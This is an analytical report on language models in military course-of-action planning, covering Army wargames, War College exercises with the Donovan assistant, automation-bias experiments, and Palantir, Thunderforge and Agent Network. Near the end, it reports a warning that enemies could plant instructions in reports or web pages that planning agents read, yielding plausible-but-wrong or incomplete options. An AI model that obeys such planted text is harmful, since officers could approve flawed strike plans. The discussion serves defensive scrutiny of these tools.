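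Another CGSC experiment shows that the amount of detail in a prompt can affect a wargame's results. In Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making*, Weist, Kepley and Major Braxton Musgrove describe wargaming two COAs with a model. For the first, they gave the model a detailed list of every friendly action, and the results consistently favored their own side. For the second, they tried both a similarly detailed prompt and a simpler one that covered only the main effort and key tasks, and the simpler prompt gave more realistic results. If a staff tested one COA with a detailed prompt and another with a simple one, the first COA could come out ahead because of its prompt.

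In one turn, a friendly battalion of three companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. The model reported that the battalion would keep 75 percent of its combat power, which the staff thought was too optimistic. The model had assumed that artillery and aircraft would be fully effective, whereas the officers had assumed, without saying so, that they would have little effect. The staff therefore ran the turn again with different assumptions:

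| Artillery | Close air support | Friendly combat power left |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Effective | 75% |
| Effective | Marginal | 70% |
| Marginal | Effective | 65% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

If the commander requires the battalion to keep at least 60 percent for its next task, the same plan passes in three cases and fails in the fourth. Weist and his coauthors conclude that the reruns proved the model's logic sound. The reruns do show that the model's answers moved in a sensible direction when the inputs changed, but not that the initial figure of 75 percent was right. More usefully, the officers discovered an assumption of their own that might have led them to discard a workable plan.

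### The brigade that wrote its options by hand

The 3rd Mobile Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used models for almost everything except writing COAs. In April 2026 it fought a large training battle at Fort Polk, Louisiana, against Geronimo, the resident opposing force. Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie (2026), all officers in the brigade, describe the planning in *Artificial Staff, Human Command*, an article for West Point's Modern War Institute.

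When an order arrived from division, an AI tool extracted the tasks, constraints and deadlines. A separate tool produced a structured draft of the mission analysis for the staff to correct. The plans officer then worked out the courses of action at a map with the commander and the operations officer, without asking a model for any. Once they had a concept, the plans officer talked through it for 20 minutes while software transcribed him and his colleagues. Thirty minutes later, another tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the brigade's order in the Army's format.

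The brigade produced three complete orders in about 23 hours each, which left its battalions two-thirds of the available time for their own planning. In a press briefing transcribed in *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation* (Wright, 2026), the commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, also said that the order for the defense was ready 72 hours ahead of time and that the battalions put in all their planned obstacles and more. He said the defense held against three chemical attacks and robots sent to breach the obstacles.

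The speed is impressive, but there was no comparison brigade without AI. The unit also brought more than 500 drones and new electronic warfare equipment, so it is hard to tell how much the planning tools contributed to the successful defense. Lajeunesse and colleagues say the warning order, the early notice that lets battalions start preparing, went out within an hour, while Bell says it went out in under half an hour.

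Saving time on paperwork changed how the staff tested its options. Bell said the staff spent an average of just over four hours wargaming. By the Army's timings for a moderately trained staff, that is enough for about six or seven turns on one plan. A model also helped challenge the COAs after people had written them.

The officers caught several kinds of error in the tools' output, including wrong unit names, phase lines (map lines that mark a force's progress) in reverse sequence, and plausible names for map markings that didn't exist in the original order. Some calculated travel times were off by 30 to 60 minutes. Lajeunesse and colleagues warn that any of these errors, if published, could have led to units missing meetings or soldiers firing on their own side.

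### Do models understand terrain?

Bell kept models away from COAs because, he said, they have a poor grasp of three-dimensional space. Neither he nor his officers describe a trial in which a model wrote COAs and did badly. Breaking Defense made his reason sound like a test result by reporting it under a headline that the brigade had found AI tools "ill-suited to tactical planning". Judging whether he was right therefore requires other evidence.

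Studies of older models mostly support him. In *Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios*, Hans, Ustun and colleagues (2025) found that models often confused directions and misread layouts when the researchers described terrain in words. Their system, which used GPT-4o, did better with a simplified map showing only the relevant features and with software that proposed possible routes. With these aids, it could choose a route and estimate where a unit would be on a given day. The paper gives worked examples rather than an accuracy rate, but it suggests that some of the weakness came from how the researchers presented the terrain. Wilcox and Metcalf also report that experiments at the Army War College found no real geospatial reasoning in language models.

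In *Mil-SCORE*, Palnitkar, Mao and colleagues (2026) asked models 60 questions about the maps and orders in a military training scenario. The best model, GPT-4o, answered 58 percent correctly. But the researchers allowed only ten steps per question, and wordier models often ran out of steps before answering, so the scores partly reflect brevity.

More abstract tests have found a weakness that is harder to attribute to the test setup. Hayashi and Hirata (2026), in *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models*, asked GPT-5.2 to pick which of three block shapes was not a rotated copy of another. People get about 79 percent right. GPT-5.2 scored 50 percent unaided and between 50 and 62.5 percent with a tool that could rotate the shapes. It scored up to 97.5 percent when the tool could also return matching shapes to the same standard view, so its main difficulty was using rotation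 to line the shapes up. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that people averaged 70 percent across 13 tasks with simple 3D objects, while the best of 16 models averaged 51.5 percent.

Newer models have closed part of the gap. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category of question about real scenes. It correctly answered 94 percent of questions about relations, such as which object is closer, compared with 87 percent for people. People still beat the base models on simulated scenes. These comparisons are only indicative, because people and models answered different subsets of the questions. The same model's results were more uneven in *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026), where it correctly answered 98 percent of questions about height and 93 percent of those about relative position, but only 27 percent of those about distance.

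Distance matters a great deal to a brigade, and the travel-time errors at Fort Polk suggest that the brigade's tools handled it poorly. Ordinary mapping software can calculate distances, so this weakness is as much a reason to connect a model to that software as to keep the model away from COAs. Bell didn't say which models his brigade used. His concern was reasonable for the ones that most of these researchers tested, but it is a weaker argument for a permanent rule. The Army Research Laboratory was still testing machine-written COAs with soldiers three months after the brigade's exercise.

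### The argument from command judgment

Lajeunesse and colleagues give another reason, which would still apply if the software improved. They argue that when a headquarters develops COAs, it decides what will be decisive, where to concentrate its strength and how much risk to take. Those decisions belong to the commander, who can't delegate her responsibility to a machine.

This is a good argument for having the commander choose, but it doesn't show that a person must write every draft. Commanders routinely choose among plans written by captains and majors, and nobody thinks they have handed over command. The Air Force's DASH-3 results also suggest that software can sometimes write drafts worth considering.

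A stronger argument for writing the options by hand is that planners learn from doing it. The plans officer at Fort Polk could explain the defense for 20 minutes because he had built it, and he presumably knew which alternatives he had rejected and why. An officer who picks a finished plan from a list may not know what the alternatives were or why they were rejected when the enemy does something unexpected. Writing first also keeps the staff from anchoring on a model's proposal.

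The drawback is that the staff keeps its own blind spots. Officers could reduce this problem by writing their plans first and then asking a model what kind of plan they have left out. The brigade's executive officer did something similar by having a model generate hard questions for a planning meeting. One of the published examples was what happens to the artillery plan if the main attack breaks through 30 minutes early. That question can improve an attack, but it won't prompt anyone to consider whether to attack at all.

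### Did the machine's analysis still influence the options?

The software's draft probably affected the COAs the staff wrote, although nobody has measured how much. The plans officer and his colleagues wrote them after software had extracted the tasks and constraints and drafted the mission analysis. Lajeunesse and colleagues say that people still had to validate the essential tasks and judge the assumptions and risks. They also say, in praise of the tool, that a staff with a structured draft "behaves fundamentally differently" from one with a blank page. That difference is also a reason to expect the draft to affect what the staff writes next.

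Most of the errors the officers reported were things the tools got wrong or made up, which a careful reader can find by checking the text against the original order. Omissions are harder to catch because there is nothing on the page to check. The MA-Bench results suggest that models often leave things out of a mission analysis.

Suppose the division's order tells the brigade to defend a ridge, but an annex allows the brigade to give up the ridge for 12 hours if this would draw the enemy into a trap. The tool lists "defend the ridge" and leaves out the permission. The commander and her planners then use their own judgment to write three good plans by hand, all of which involve holding the ridge without ever giving it up. They never consider withdrawing and counterattacking because they don't know they're allowed to.

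The brigade had some protection against this because Bell wrote his own intent, and experienced officers who know the division's order can notice when a summary leaves something out. The officers' article doesn't include the machine's draft, the problem statement or the rejected COAs, so readers can't compare them.

An experiment could measure the effect by giving two similar staffs the same order, one with a model's mission analysis and one without, and having both write their COAs by hand. If the first staff's options were consistently narrower or more aggressive, the model's analysis would be the likely cause. A unit that can't run this experiment could have one officer read the whole order and write a problem statement before looking at the model's version, then bring any differences to the commander.

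## How officers treated a machine's first draft

Until somebody runs such an experiment, the closest evidence comes from two exercises in July 2025 at the US Army War College, a school for senior officers. In both, officers used Donovan, a planning assistant from Scale AI. Wilcox and Metcalf describe the exercises in their article on AI in command staffs. They worry about anchoring, the influence of the first proposal people see on their later judgment, and automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output over other evidence.

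### A milder policy that left out Taiwan

On July 1, students in the Army's basic course for strategists had to propose American policy after a Chinese cyberattack. They dropped Donovan's escalatory first recommendation and settled on a far less aggressive proposal. Wilcox and Metcalf don't reproduce either proposal, so readers can't tell whether the model suggested, for example, economic sanctions or an attack on Chinese military networks.

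This does not rule out anchoring, because people can move a long way from an anchor and still be influenced by it. Suppose the model's draft rated 9 on a ten-point scale of aggressiveness, the students' policy rated 5, and they would have proposed a 3 on their own. The draft would have made their policy more aggressive, even though the policy was much milder than the draft. If they would have proposed a 5 anyway, the draft made no difference. Telling these cases apart would have required a similar group working without Donovan, and the article mentions no such group.

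The students also left out Taiwan, which China claims and the United States helps to arm. Donovan's output didn't mention the island either, and neither did the scenario or the students' papers, so nothing in the exercise material pointed the model toward it. The lead facilitator noticed the omission at the end because earlier classes had included Taiwan. The facilitator said student proposals had left it out ever since it stopped being a popular topic in the news.

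Wilcox and Metcalf blame Taiwan's omission on the way such models work. They argue that a model can only extend patterns from past text, whereas commanders have to reason about situations without precedent. One exercise can't establish that, and Taiwan is a poor example of something without precedent. A model trained on decades of writing about China could probably have named it if a student had asked which regional disputes the policy ignored. The article doesn't say whether anyone asked. The facilitator's remark also suggests that these students might well have forgotten Taiwan without any software. The exercise is better evidence that a model can repeat its users' omissions when it works from their material.

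### "The machine said it was okay"

On July 18, officers in a course for theater army staffs, which plan for whole regions, played a war game set in the Pacific. The organizers at first discouraged one team from using Donovan because of problems in earlier experiments. As soon as they allowed it, still early in the game, the team asked Donovan, then running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, for solutions. The team went ahead with Donovan's plan, which looked sound but did not account for limits on resources.

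Thirty minutes into play, the officers realized the plan was flawed, but one of them defended it: "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team's attachment to the plan delayed necessary changes and nearly made the team lose the game. In the Army's terms, the plan was not feasible, so the team should have screened it out before play began.

The War College already had reason to expect this kind of mistake. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) describes a weeklong war game that May in which the college's staff tried Donovan. The software guessed at movement times instead of calculating them, and it retained little of earlier exchanges. The program that paid for the licenses could not fund further development, so Donovan did not improve. Neither article links these faults to the July plan,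 but software that guesses at arithmetic could easily propose more than a force can supply.

Wilcox had once been more hopeful. In a 2024 article for War Room, he and William Barry looked forward to a tireless adviser that would replace "hastily created menus of courses of action by fatigued staff officers". But the team seems to have accepted Donovan's plan rather hastily.

The incident shows that a bad option can stay under consideration after people have found its flaw. It doesn't show how often this happens or how much the software contributed, since officers also defend bad plans that their colleagues wrote. Only one person is on record as deferring to the machine, and the team did eventually adjust. Each exercise was a single event that Wilcox and Metcalf observed without controls, and they concede that their evidence from both is "anecdotal and experiential".

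Research on flight crews suggests that software could make such mistakes more likely by reducing discussion within a team. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes a comparison between crews that received automated cues and crews that used only a paper checklist. When the cues were wrong, the crews with automation made more errors by following them, and they also talked less with one another before deciding. In a planning staff, less discussion might mean that nobody asks about fuel.

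### The assistant that took people's eyes off the map

Controlled experiments can separate the effect of a tool from the habits of its users, although the available ones involve much simpler tasks than planning a campaign. CAE, a simulation company, and Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) tested an assistant that suggested actions in a simulated site-protection task (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*).

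The participants were ten CAE employees, none with military experience. Each used a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed response unit and an emergency vehicle to investigate and resolve threats, from lost civilians to armed intruders. Everyone played under four conditions, facing either five threats in succession or 14 that could overlap, each with and without the assistant. The researchers recorded what happened to the threats, tracked the participants' eye movements, and asked about workload, usability and trust.

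| | Five threats, alone | Five threats, with assistant | 14 threats, alone | 14 threats, with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated | 100% | 96% | 84% | 67% |
| Threats resolved | 80% | 76% | 42% | 41% |

When there were 14 threats, participants investigated about two fewer with the assistant than without it. The other differences, including those in response time, were not statistically significant. Divided attention may explain the drop, since eye tracking showed that participants spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant's text and correspondingly less watching the simulation. They rarely questioned what they read, asking roughly one substantial question per session. They trusted the assistant less when they were busy.

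The researchers found most of the model's suggestions credible, but it made some mistakes like Donovan's. When a participant asked for more armed units, it replied that they were available, although there was only one armed unit.

Price and colleagues did not report how often people followed the suggestions, so the experiment provides little evidence about anchoring or automation bias. It provides better evidence that reading a model's advice takes attention, though that result comes from only ten novices using an unpolished text window. The design also limited what participants could compare. One model wrote a complete course of action before play began, and a second turned it into a suggested next step, but participants saw only one suggested step at a time, never the complete plan or any alternative.

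### Cadets, aircraft and wrong advice

A larger experiment directly tested whether future officers accept bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The two groups were similar in age, and everyone had attended university. The cadets did the task in May 2025, and the others had done it in 2022.

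Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. They then had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten partly obscured aircraft. In most rounds, after answering, they received advice supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep their answer or switch. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing. The experiment therefore tested reactions to advice labeled as AI, not to the output of a real program.

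In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and members of the public 9.0 percent. These figures include rounds with correct advice, which could not have misled anyone. Looking only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusting for differences such as practice scores, the researchers estimated that 8.3 percent of cadets and 18.2 percent of the public would follow it.

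Distrust appeared to be far more common. Cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of the easier rounds, and the public did so in 45.1 percent. But these figures may well exaggerate distrust. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. Yet the 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, with AI advice in 44 percent of them. That makes about 519 rounds with advice, and the published results cover 516. The count therefore seems to include nearly every round with AI advice, even when the advice matched the first answer. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

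Distrusting a machine can still be deadly. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

The cadets also took the source's quality into account, switching answers 8.5 percent of the time when it was well tested and 4.6 percent when it was not. Whether the source was an AI or a person made little difference. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) credits their education, but the experiment didn't train anybody, and the groups differed in other ways. Cadets averaged 77 percent in the practice rounds, while the public averaged 52 percent, which is close to chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take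 advice. The gap between the groups' responses remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

Better software won't necessarily make people more careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Suppose a tool is wrong 30 percent of the time and officers follow a fifth of its bad advice. They would go wrong in 6 percent of cases. A better tool might be wrong only 5 percent of the time, but officers might follow three-fifths of its bad advice. They would then go wrong in just 3 percent of cases, but they would catch only 40 percent of the tool's errors, down from 80 percent.

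### Strikes that a machine recommended

Israeli soldiers were more reluctant to approve a strike when the recommendation came from software. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross tested a replica of a real targeting system in two experiments. A total of 2,015 military personnel took part, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

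*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants approved strikes less readily if AI, and not a human intelligence officer, had supplied the information, especially when many bystanders might die. More detailed information closed the gap. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations. A commenter on the Schneier post also reasonably questioned whether soldiers in a study behave as they would in a war.

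Even skeptical officers may approve more force if software proposes it more often. Shereshevsky argues on theoretical grounds that armies have often held back partly because they could not find and attack every lawful target. In his illustration, human analysts identify 100 targets in a year and an AI system generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. An officer who approved 80 percent of the analysts' targets would authorize 80 strikes, while one who approved only 10 percent of the system's targets would authorize 1,825.

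### One suggestion is not a list

All three experiments gave people a complete set of choices, so nobody had to notice that one was missing. An aircraft was either friendly or hostile, and cadets could always pick either answer. Israeli participants could always decline a strike, and the people guarding the site could send any unit they had, whatever the assistant suggested. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test a related problem, whether people fail to act when a system doesn't prompt them.

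An officer can therefore be good at rejecting bad advice and still be limited by a bad list of options. For example, the commander who turned down her staff's recommended attack on the bridge chose another assault from the same list.

Aircraft identification also has a correct answer that a cadet could check against a guide, while a list of plans usually doesn't. A better test would give officers several workable plans, randomly remove a restrained one, and count how often they asked for it. Varying whether the list appeared to come from a model or a human staff would show whether officers question one more than the other.

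### Thinking first and asking the model later

Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that people think about a problem before "running it by" a model, and that officers stop using the software whenever they no longer understand the plan. The July 18 team did wait before consulting Donovan, but Wilcox and Metcalf think the team anchored on Donovan's answer anyway. The article doesn't say whether the team had written its own plan by then. If it hadn't, the officers had nothing to compare with Donovan's.

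The best controlled evidence on timing comes from civilians. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to act as city council members and decide whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had polluted. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents and write an essay defending their decision. Some had a chatbot throughout, some only for the first third of the time, some only for the last third, and some not at all. Essays earned points mainly for valid arguments and good use of sources.

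| Access to the chatbot | Average score, 10 minutes | Average score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people did best when they had the chatbot from the start. With 30 minutes, those who began on their own scored higher. The differences between individual groups at 30 minutes were not statistically significant, but the overall reversal between the two time limits was. People who had the chatbot throughout the longer session saw an average of 6.7 valid arguments in its answers but used only 4.4 in their essays. Even with the extra time, they found almost no arguments beyond those the chatbot had supplied, whereas people who started alone found about two more.

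Requiring staff to draft before they consult the model therefore suits a staff with a day to plan better than one with a few minutes. Under time pressure, late access to the model was the worst arrangement, probably because people had too little time left to use its answers. The participants wrote essays rather than military plans and weren't officers, but the tradeoff should be familiar to any staff that has had to skip steps.

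Writing a draft before seeing the machine's also protects only partly against its influence. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists recorded their own assessment before seeing an AI's, then gave the two nearly equal weight in their final answer. They moved toward the AI's assessment whether or not this made them more accurate, and the effect was stronger under time pressure.

The opposite risk is that people become too attached to their own draft. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of customer reviews influenced people most when they came first. People who had already read the reviews often didn't revise their opinion at all. That protects them from a bad summary but could also lead them to ignore a useful correction. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 participants gave an answer, rated their confidence from one to five, and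 then saw an AI's different answer. Each extra point of confidence cut the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 42 percent. If someone at level three had an even chance of switching, someone at level five would switch about a quarter of the time.

Whether a model's first draft improves the list depends on how these risks balance. Suppose a staff working alone misses a workable restrained option 40 percent of the time, and a model independently misses it 50 percent of the time. A staff that starts from the model's draft keeps every option in it, but when the draft lacks the restrained option, anchoring raises the staff's chance of missing it to 70 percent. The option is then absent from the final list 0.5 × 0.7 = 35 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent when the staff works alone.

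If the staff drafts first, it can still add the option when the model suggests it. Let *a* be the probability that the officers accept such an addition. The option is then absent with probability

0.4 × (1 − 0.5*a*)

If the staff always accept the model's useful addition, the option is missing 20 percent of the time. If they accept it half the time, it is missing 30 percent of the time. Having the staff draft first does worse than having the model draft first only when the staff accept fewer than one useful addition in four. These numbers are invented, but they show why a staff that drafts first also has to take the model's additions seriously. Neither order helps when the staff and the model miss the same thing, as the students and Donovan did with Taiwan.

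The water experiment gives some reason to hope that people will accept additions. Of the 48 people who had 30 minutes and used the chatbot last, 15 made their essays more balanced after consulting it. Eight people who had argued only against the company's offer added an average of two arguments in its favor. One of them had asked only whether the city should accept or reject the offer, and the chatbot listed arguments for each.

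## Planning tools for higher commands: Palantir's demonstration, Thunderforge and Agent Network

The Pentagon is also building planning tools for the headquarters that would run a war against China or Russia. Outsiders know these tools mainly from official announcements, vendors' papers and a promotional video, so it is unclear how much of the software works yet.

### Three ways to attack a tank

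In 2023 the data company Palantir released a video promoting its Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), which lets organizations use language models on private networks. In the video, an operator who monitors eastern Europe receives an alert that enemy equipment has gathered in a field 30 kilometers from friendly forces. The operator asks a chatbot which enemy units are in the area and orders better imagery, and a Reaper drone finds a T-80 tank.

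AI News lists the operator's next request as "Generate three courses of action to target this enemy equipment". Vice's *Palantir Demos AI to Fight Wars* quotes almost the same words from the narration. The three options are to attack the tank with an F-16 fighter, long-range artillery, or Javelin anti-tank missiles. The operator then sends all three up the chain of command.

Because the request was to "target" the tank, the commander could choose only how to attack it. The options did not include watching the tank, pulling friendly troops back or warning the other side. The three options would probably still pass the Army's test of being distinguishable, since they differ in ways that matter to the people carrying them out. A Javelin team, for example, has to get within a few kilometers of the tank, while an artillery crew doesn't.

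Whether this is a problem depends on whether the two sides are already fighting, which the published accounts don't make clear. In a war, an enemy tank within range is an ordinary target. Engadget's *Palantir shows off an AI that can go to war* describes enemy forces massing near a border, which could also happen before a war. In that case, any of the three options might start a war, and an operator would have limited the list to attacks by typing one verb. A request for three ways to protect friendly forces from the tank would have allowed both the same strikes and more cautious plans.

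Vice complained that the human does little more than ask the chatbot what to do and approve its actions, and Engadget complained that the operator seems to nod along. They fairly criticize how little anyone weighs the options, but they understate the operator's influence. Palantir's promised safeguards include limits on what the models can see and do, and a digital record of each operation. The limits would not have shown the commander that every option was an attack, though the record might let an investigator find the wording of the request later.

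*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the video illustrated capabilities that Palantir was still planning, so it doesn't show what a real model would have answered. It is better evidence of what the company thought a military customer would ask for.

Military headquarters have since begun using some of those capabilities. American forces used Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that Palantir runs for the Pentagon, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. According to CSIS, the software marks possible targets, then proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons to strike them. Users can compare these options by time to strike, distance and fuel. A former Maven official said language models can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action.

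"Course of action" can mean something narrower in this setting than in Army planning. In March 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, praised Maven for taking users from identifying a target to a course of action and then to action, all in one system. The target comes first in that sequence, so the course of action is a way of dealing with it. An Army staff starts with a mission, which it might accomplish without attacking that target.

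### What Thunderforge is supposed to do

Thunderforge starts from broader questions. It is a project of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. It is for two headquarters, European Command and Indo-Pacific Command (now called Pacific Command). DIU chose Scale AI to lead the project in March 2025. Scale AI's *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025) says that Microsoft supplies language models and the defense company Anduril supplies modeling and simulation software.

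DIU had asked companies for software that could summarize large amounts of information, draft operation plans and orders, and automatically wargame courses of action. The software also had to compare each plan's advantages, disadvantages and risks, according to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming*. The first uses were to include planning campaigns and dividing resources across a region. Campaign planning leaves more room for restraint than a request to target a tank, because a campaign plan can include moving ships as a warning or reinforcing an ally.

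The agents have two jobs that could affect the list of options differently. One is to criticize plans. An IEEE Spectrum article excerpted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* describes several agents examining a plan from the viewpoints of different military domains and pointing out weaknesses that human planners have missed. Such criticism could improve the options or lead planners to drop some, but it wouldn't necessarily add any.

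The other job is to write the options. DIU's announcement, quoted by Futurism, said planners would be able to "generate multiple courses of action". Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) says Thunderforge is more about steps that take expertise and judgment, such as developing courses of action, than about finishing paperwork quickly.

### How a simulator can favor one kind of plan

Thunderforge connects its agents to simulators. A planner types a question in ordinary language, an agent runs a simulation and summarizes the results, and other agents can change the variables and run it again. SAFE-SiM, one of the first simulators in the system, comes from the Pentagon research agency DARPA and models operations from the seafloor to space, including cyber operations.

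This addresses the difficulty of using the military's hundreds of specialized models, many of which need an expert to operate them and take days to run. According to Scale AI, rigorous modeling is often the first part of planning that staffs abandon in a crisis. A simulator can also catch errors in a language model's guesses about fuel or travel times.

A simulator can test only what it represents. It can estimate the number of ships a missile attack would sink much more easily than the chance that a foreign government would back down after a warning. Scale AI wants to give planners "validated" courses of action and help them find those with the best chance of success. A plan that relies on persuasion could do badly in that comparison because the simulator leaves out the effects of persuasion.

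Suppose a rival is preparing to invade an island. Plan A is to wait and attack the landing ships, which holds the island in 70 percent of simulated battles. Plan B is to put troops on the island now and make sure the rival knows they are there. If the invasion comes anyway, plan B holds the island only 55 percent of the time, so the simulator ranks it second. Now suppose that seeing the troops would also give the rival an even chance of calling off the invasion. Plan B's true chance of keeping the island is

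0.5 + (0.5 × 0.55) = 0.775

or 77.5 percent, and half the time there would be no battle. These numbers are invented, and in practice nobody would know the chance of deterring the invasion so precisely. Planners could try several values to see when the ranking changes. If they leave deterrence out, they are in effect assuming that its chance of working is zero.

Scale AI says the system could run hundreds of thousands of variations and then give planners "a structured set" of scenarios to pick from. As with the Air Force's 300 options per problem, someone has to decide how to narrow them down. According to the paper's foreword, agentic systems will "deliver every option", but in a later, more realistic passage, commanders would focus on "AI-curated options".

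### From announcement to exercise

Indo-Pacific Command planned to use Thunderforge in the second half of Pacific Sentry 2025, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. In Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*, Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, said the command was already using a large language model to assess courses of action and would now add agents and simulation. The interview took place the week before, so it contains no results. IEEE Spectrum reported that the command tested some of Thunderforge's functions in a tabletop exercise that June, probably the same event.

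Stephenson used the word "assessment", which suggests that the software evaluated existing plans. If so, it could have moved an option down the list, but the exercise wouldn't show whether it could write a good one. Neither account describes the plans or what the staff changed because of the software.

| Function | Latest public status |
|---|---|
| Assessing courses of action | Indo-Pacific Command planned to use it in Pacific Sentry 2025; no published results |
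| Writing courses of action | Announced in March 2025; no published examples |
| Testing plans in simulators | Tests of Thunderforge under way at both commands in January 2026; no published results |
| Updating plans from live sensor data | "Not yet a capability" in January 2026, according to Scale AI |

Scale AI's wording is sometimes more cautious than its slogans. In the company blog post *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, Tadross and Jonker (2026) say that agents "will be designed to" run thousands of simulations overnight to test courses of action. This feature is planned, and planners may not have it yet.

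### The claim of 36 percent faster analysis

The most specific performance figure appeared in the fall of 2026. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes a Breaking Defense item about a Scale AI eBook on agents in military planning. According to the summary, independent tests by "a leading defense research organization" found that planning teams completed mission analysis 36 percent faster and that their work was as good as or better than that of control groups.

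A comparison with control groups would be stronger evidence than most military trials of language models have produced. But no public report of the test seems to be available, so for now the figure rests on Scale AI's promotion and summaries of it. These sources don't name the research organization, give the number of teams, explain who judged quality, or clearly state that the teams used Thunderforge.

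The claim is also broader in the advertising. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page for the eBook, applies the figure to all "strategic and operational planning time", but mission analysis is only one step in planning. If a staff spends 30 hours planning, 10 of them on mission analysis, cutting that step by 36 percent saves 3.6 hours, or 12 percent of the total. If "36 percent faster" instead means 36 percent more work per hour, the saving is about 2.6 hours, or 9 percent.

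The figure concerns the speed and quality of analysis, and the available accounts don't show that the teams considered a wider range of options. A staff might use the time saved to develop a fourth course of action, or the commander might decide earlier. Two teams could also write equally good analyses that lead to the same three attacks.

### Criticism of the agents, and the developers' replies

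Bryce Goodman, who leads Thunderforge for DIU, acknowledges that language models can invent answers. IEEE Spectrum gives the example of a convincing plan that sends a warship through Australia. A planner could catch that error by checking a map, but it would be harder to notice that the plan left out an option, such as keeping the warship in port.

Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* reports a more general objection from Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP. A language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it writes. Sikka argues that it will make things up when a task requires more, and he urges extreme care wherever accuracy matters. The argument is weaker against a system like Thunderforge, because a model can write out more steps or pass the calculation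 to a simulator. However, even a simulator that calculates correctly can't identify the best plan if the agent never submits that plan to it.

Scale AI concedes that the standard measures of AI reliability are immature and that a convincing explanation can hide an error. It also warns that an enemy could plant instructions in the reports or web pages that an agent reads, and so produce "plausible-but-wrong courses of action" that hurried officers approve. Such instructions could also make the agent omit a good option. The company proposes repeated testing, simulated attacks on the software, and checks on where important data came from. Those measures are sensible, but testers would also have to look for missing options, for example by giving the system problems for which experts have already listed several different kinds of answer.

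Scale AI also wants to move commanders from being "in the loop", where they review each step, to being "on the loop", where they set goals and supervise. The company says that agents would take the first pass at interpreting events and proposing responses, while people "set intent, apply judgment, and own the risk". In the Army's terms, agents would do much of the mission analysis and write the first draft of the courses of action. Restrained options drop out most easily at these steps, so a commander who supervised only the finished plans would have less chance of noticing that they were missing.

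### What the Pentagon says about Agent Network

Agent Network might start work without a planner's question. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, listed it among seven priority projects in its January AI strategy. The strategy described agents for "battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

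The Department of War's June launch announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, puts more weight on the second half of that range. It mentions targeting repeatedly but doesn't mention campaign planning. It says agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into "clearly presented options for commanders within seconds". The first partners are Pacific Command, European Command and Southern Command, which covers Central and South America and the Caribbean. The software builds on Palantir's work for Maven and on technology from Lumbra, a smaller company that coordinates AI agents.

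The announcement contains no sample list of options, so it's unclear whether "options" means only different ways to strike or also includes tracking, warning and waiting. Defense One described them as targeting options, a natural reading given the title. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing" during development and fielding. Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network*, a summary from that summer, says two senior officials review the priority projects every month. No test results seem to have become public by early December 2026.

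### Who decides which options appear?

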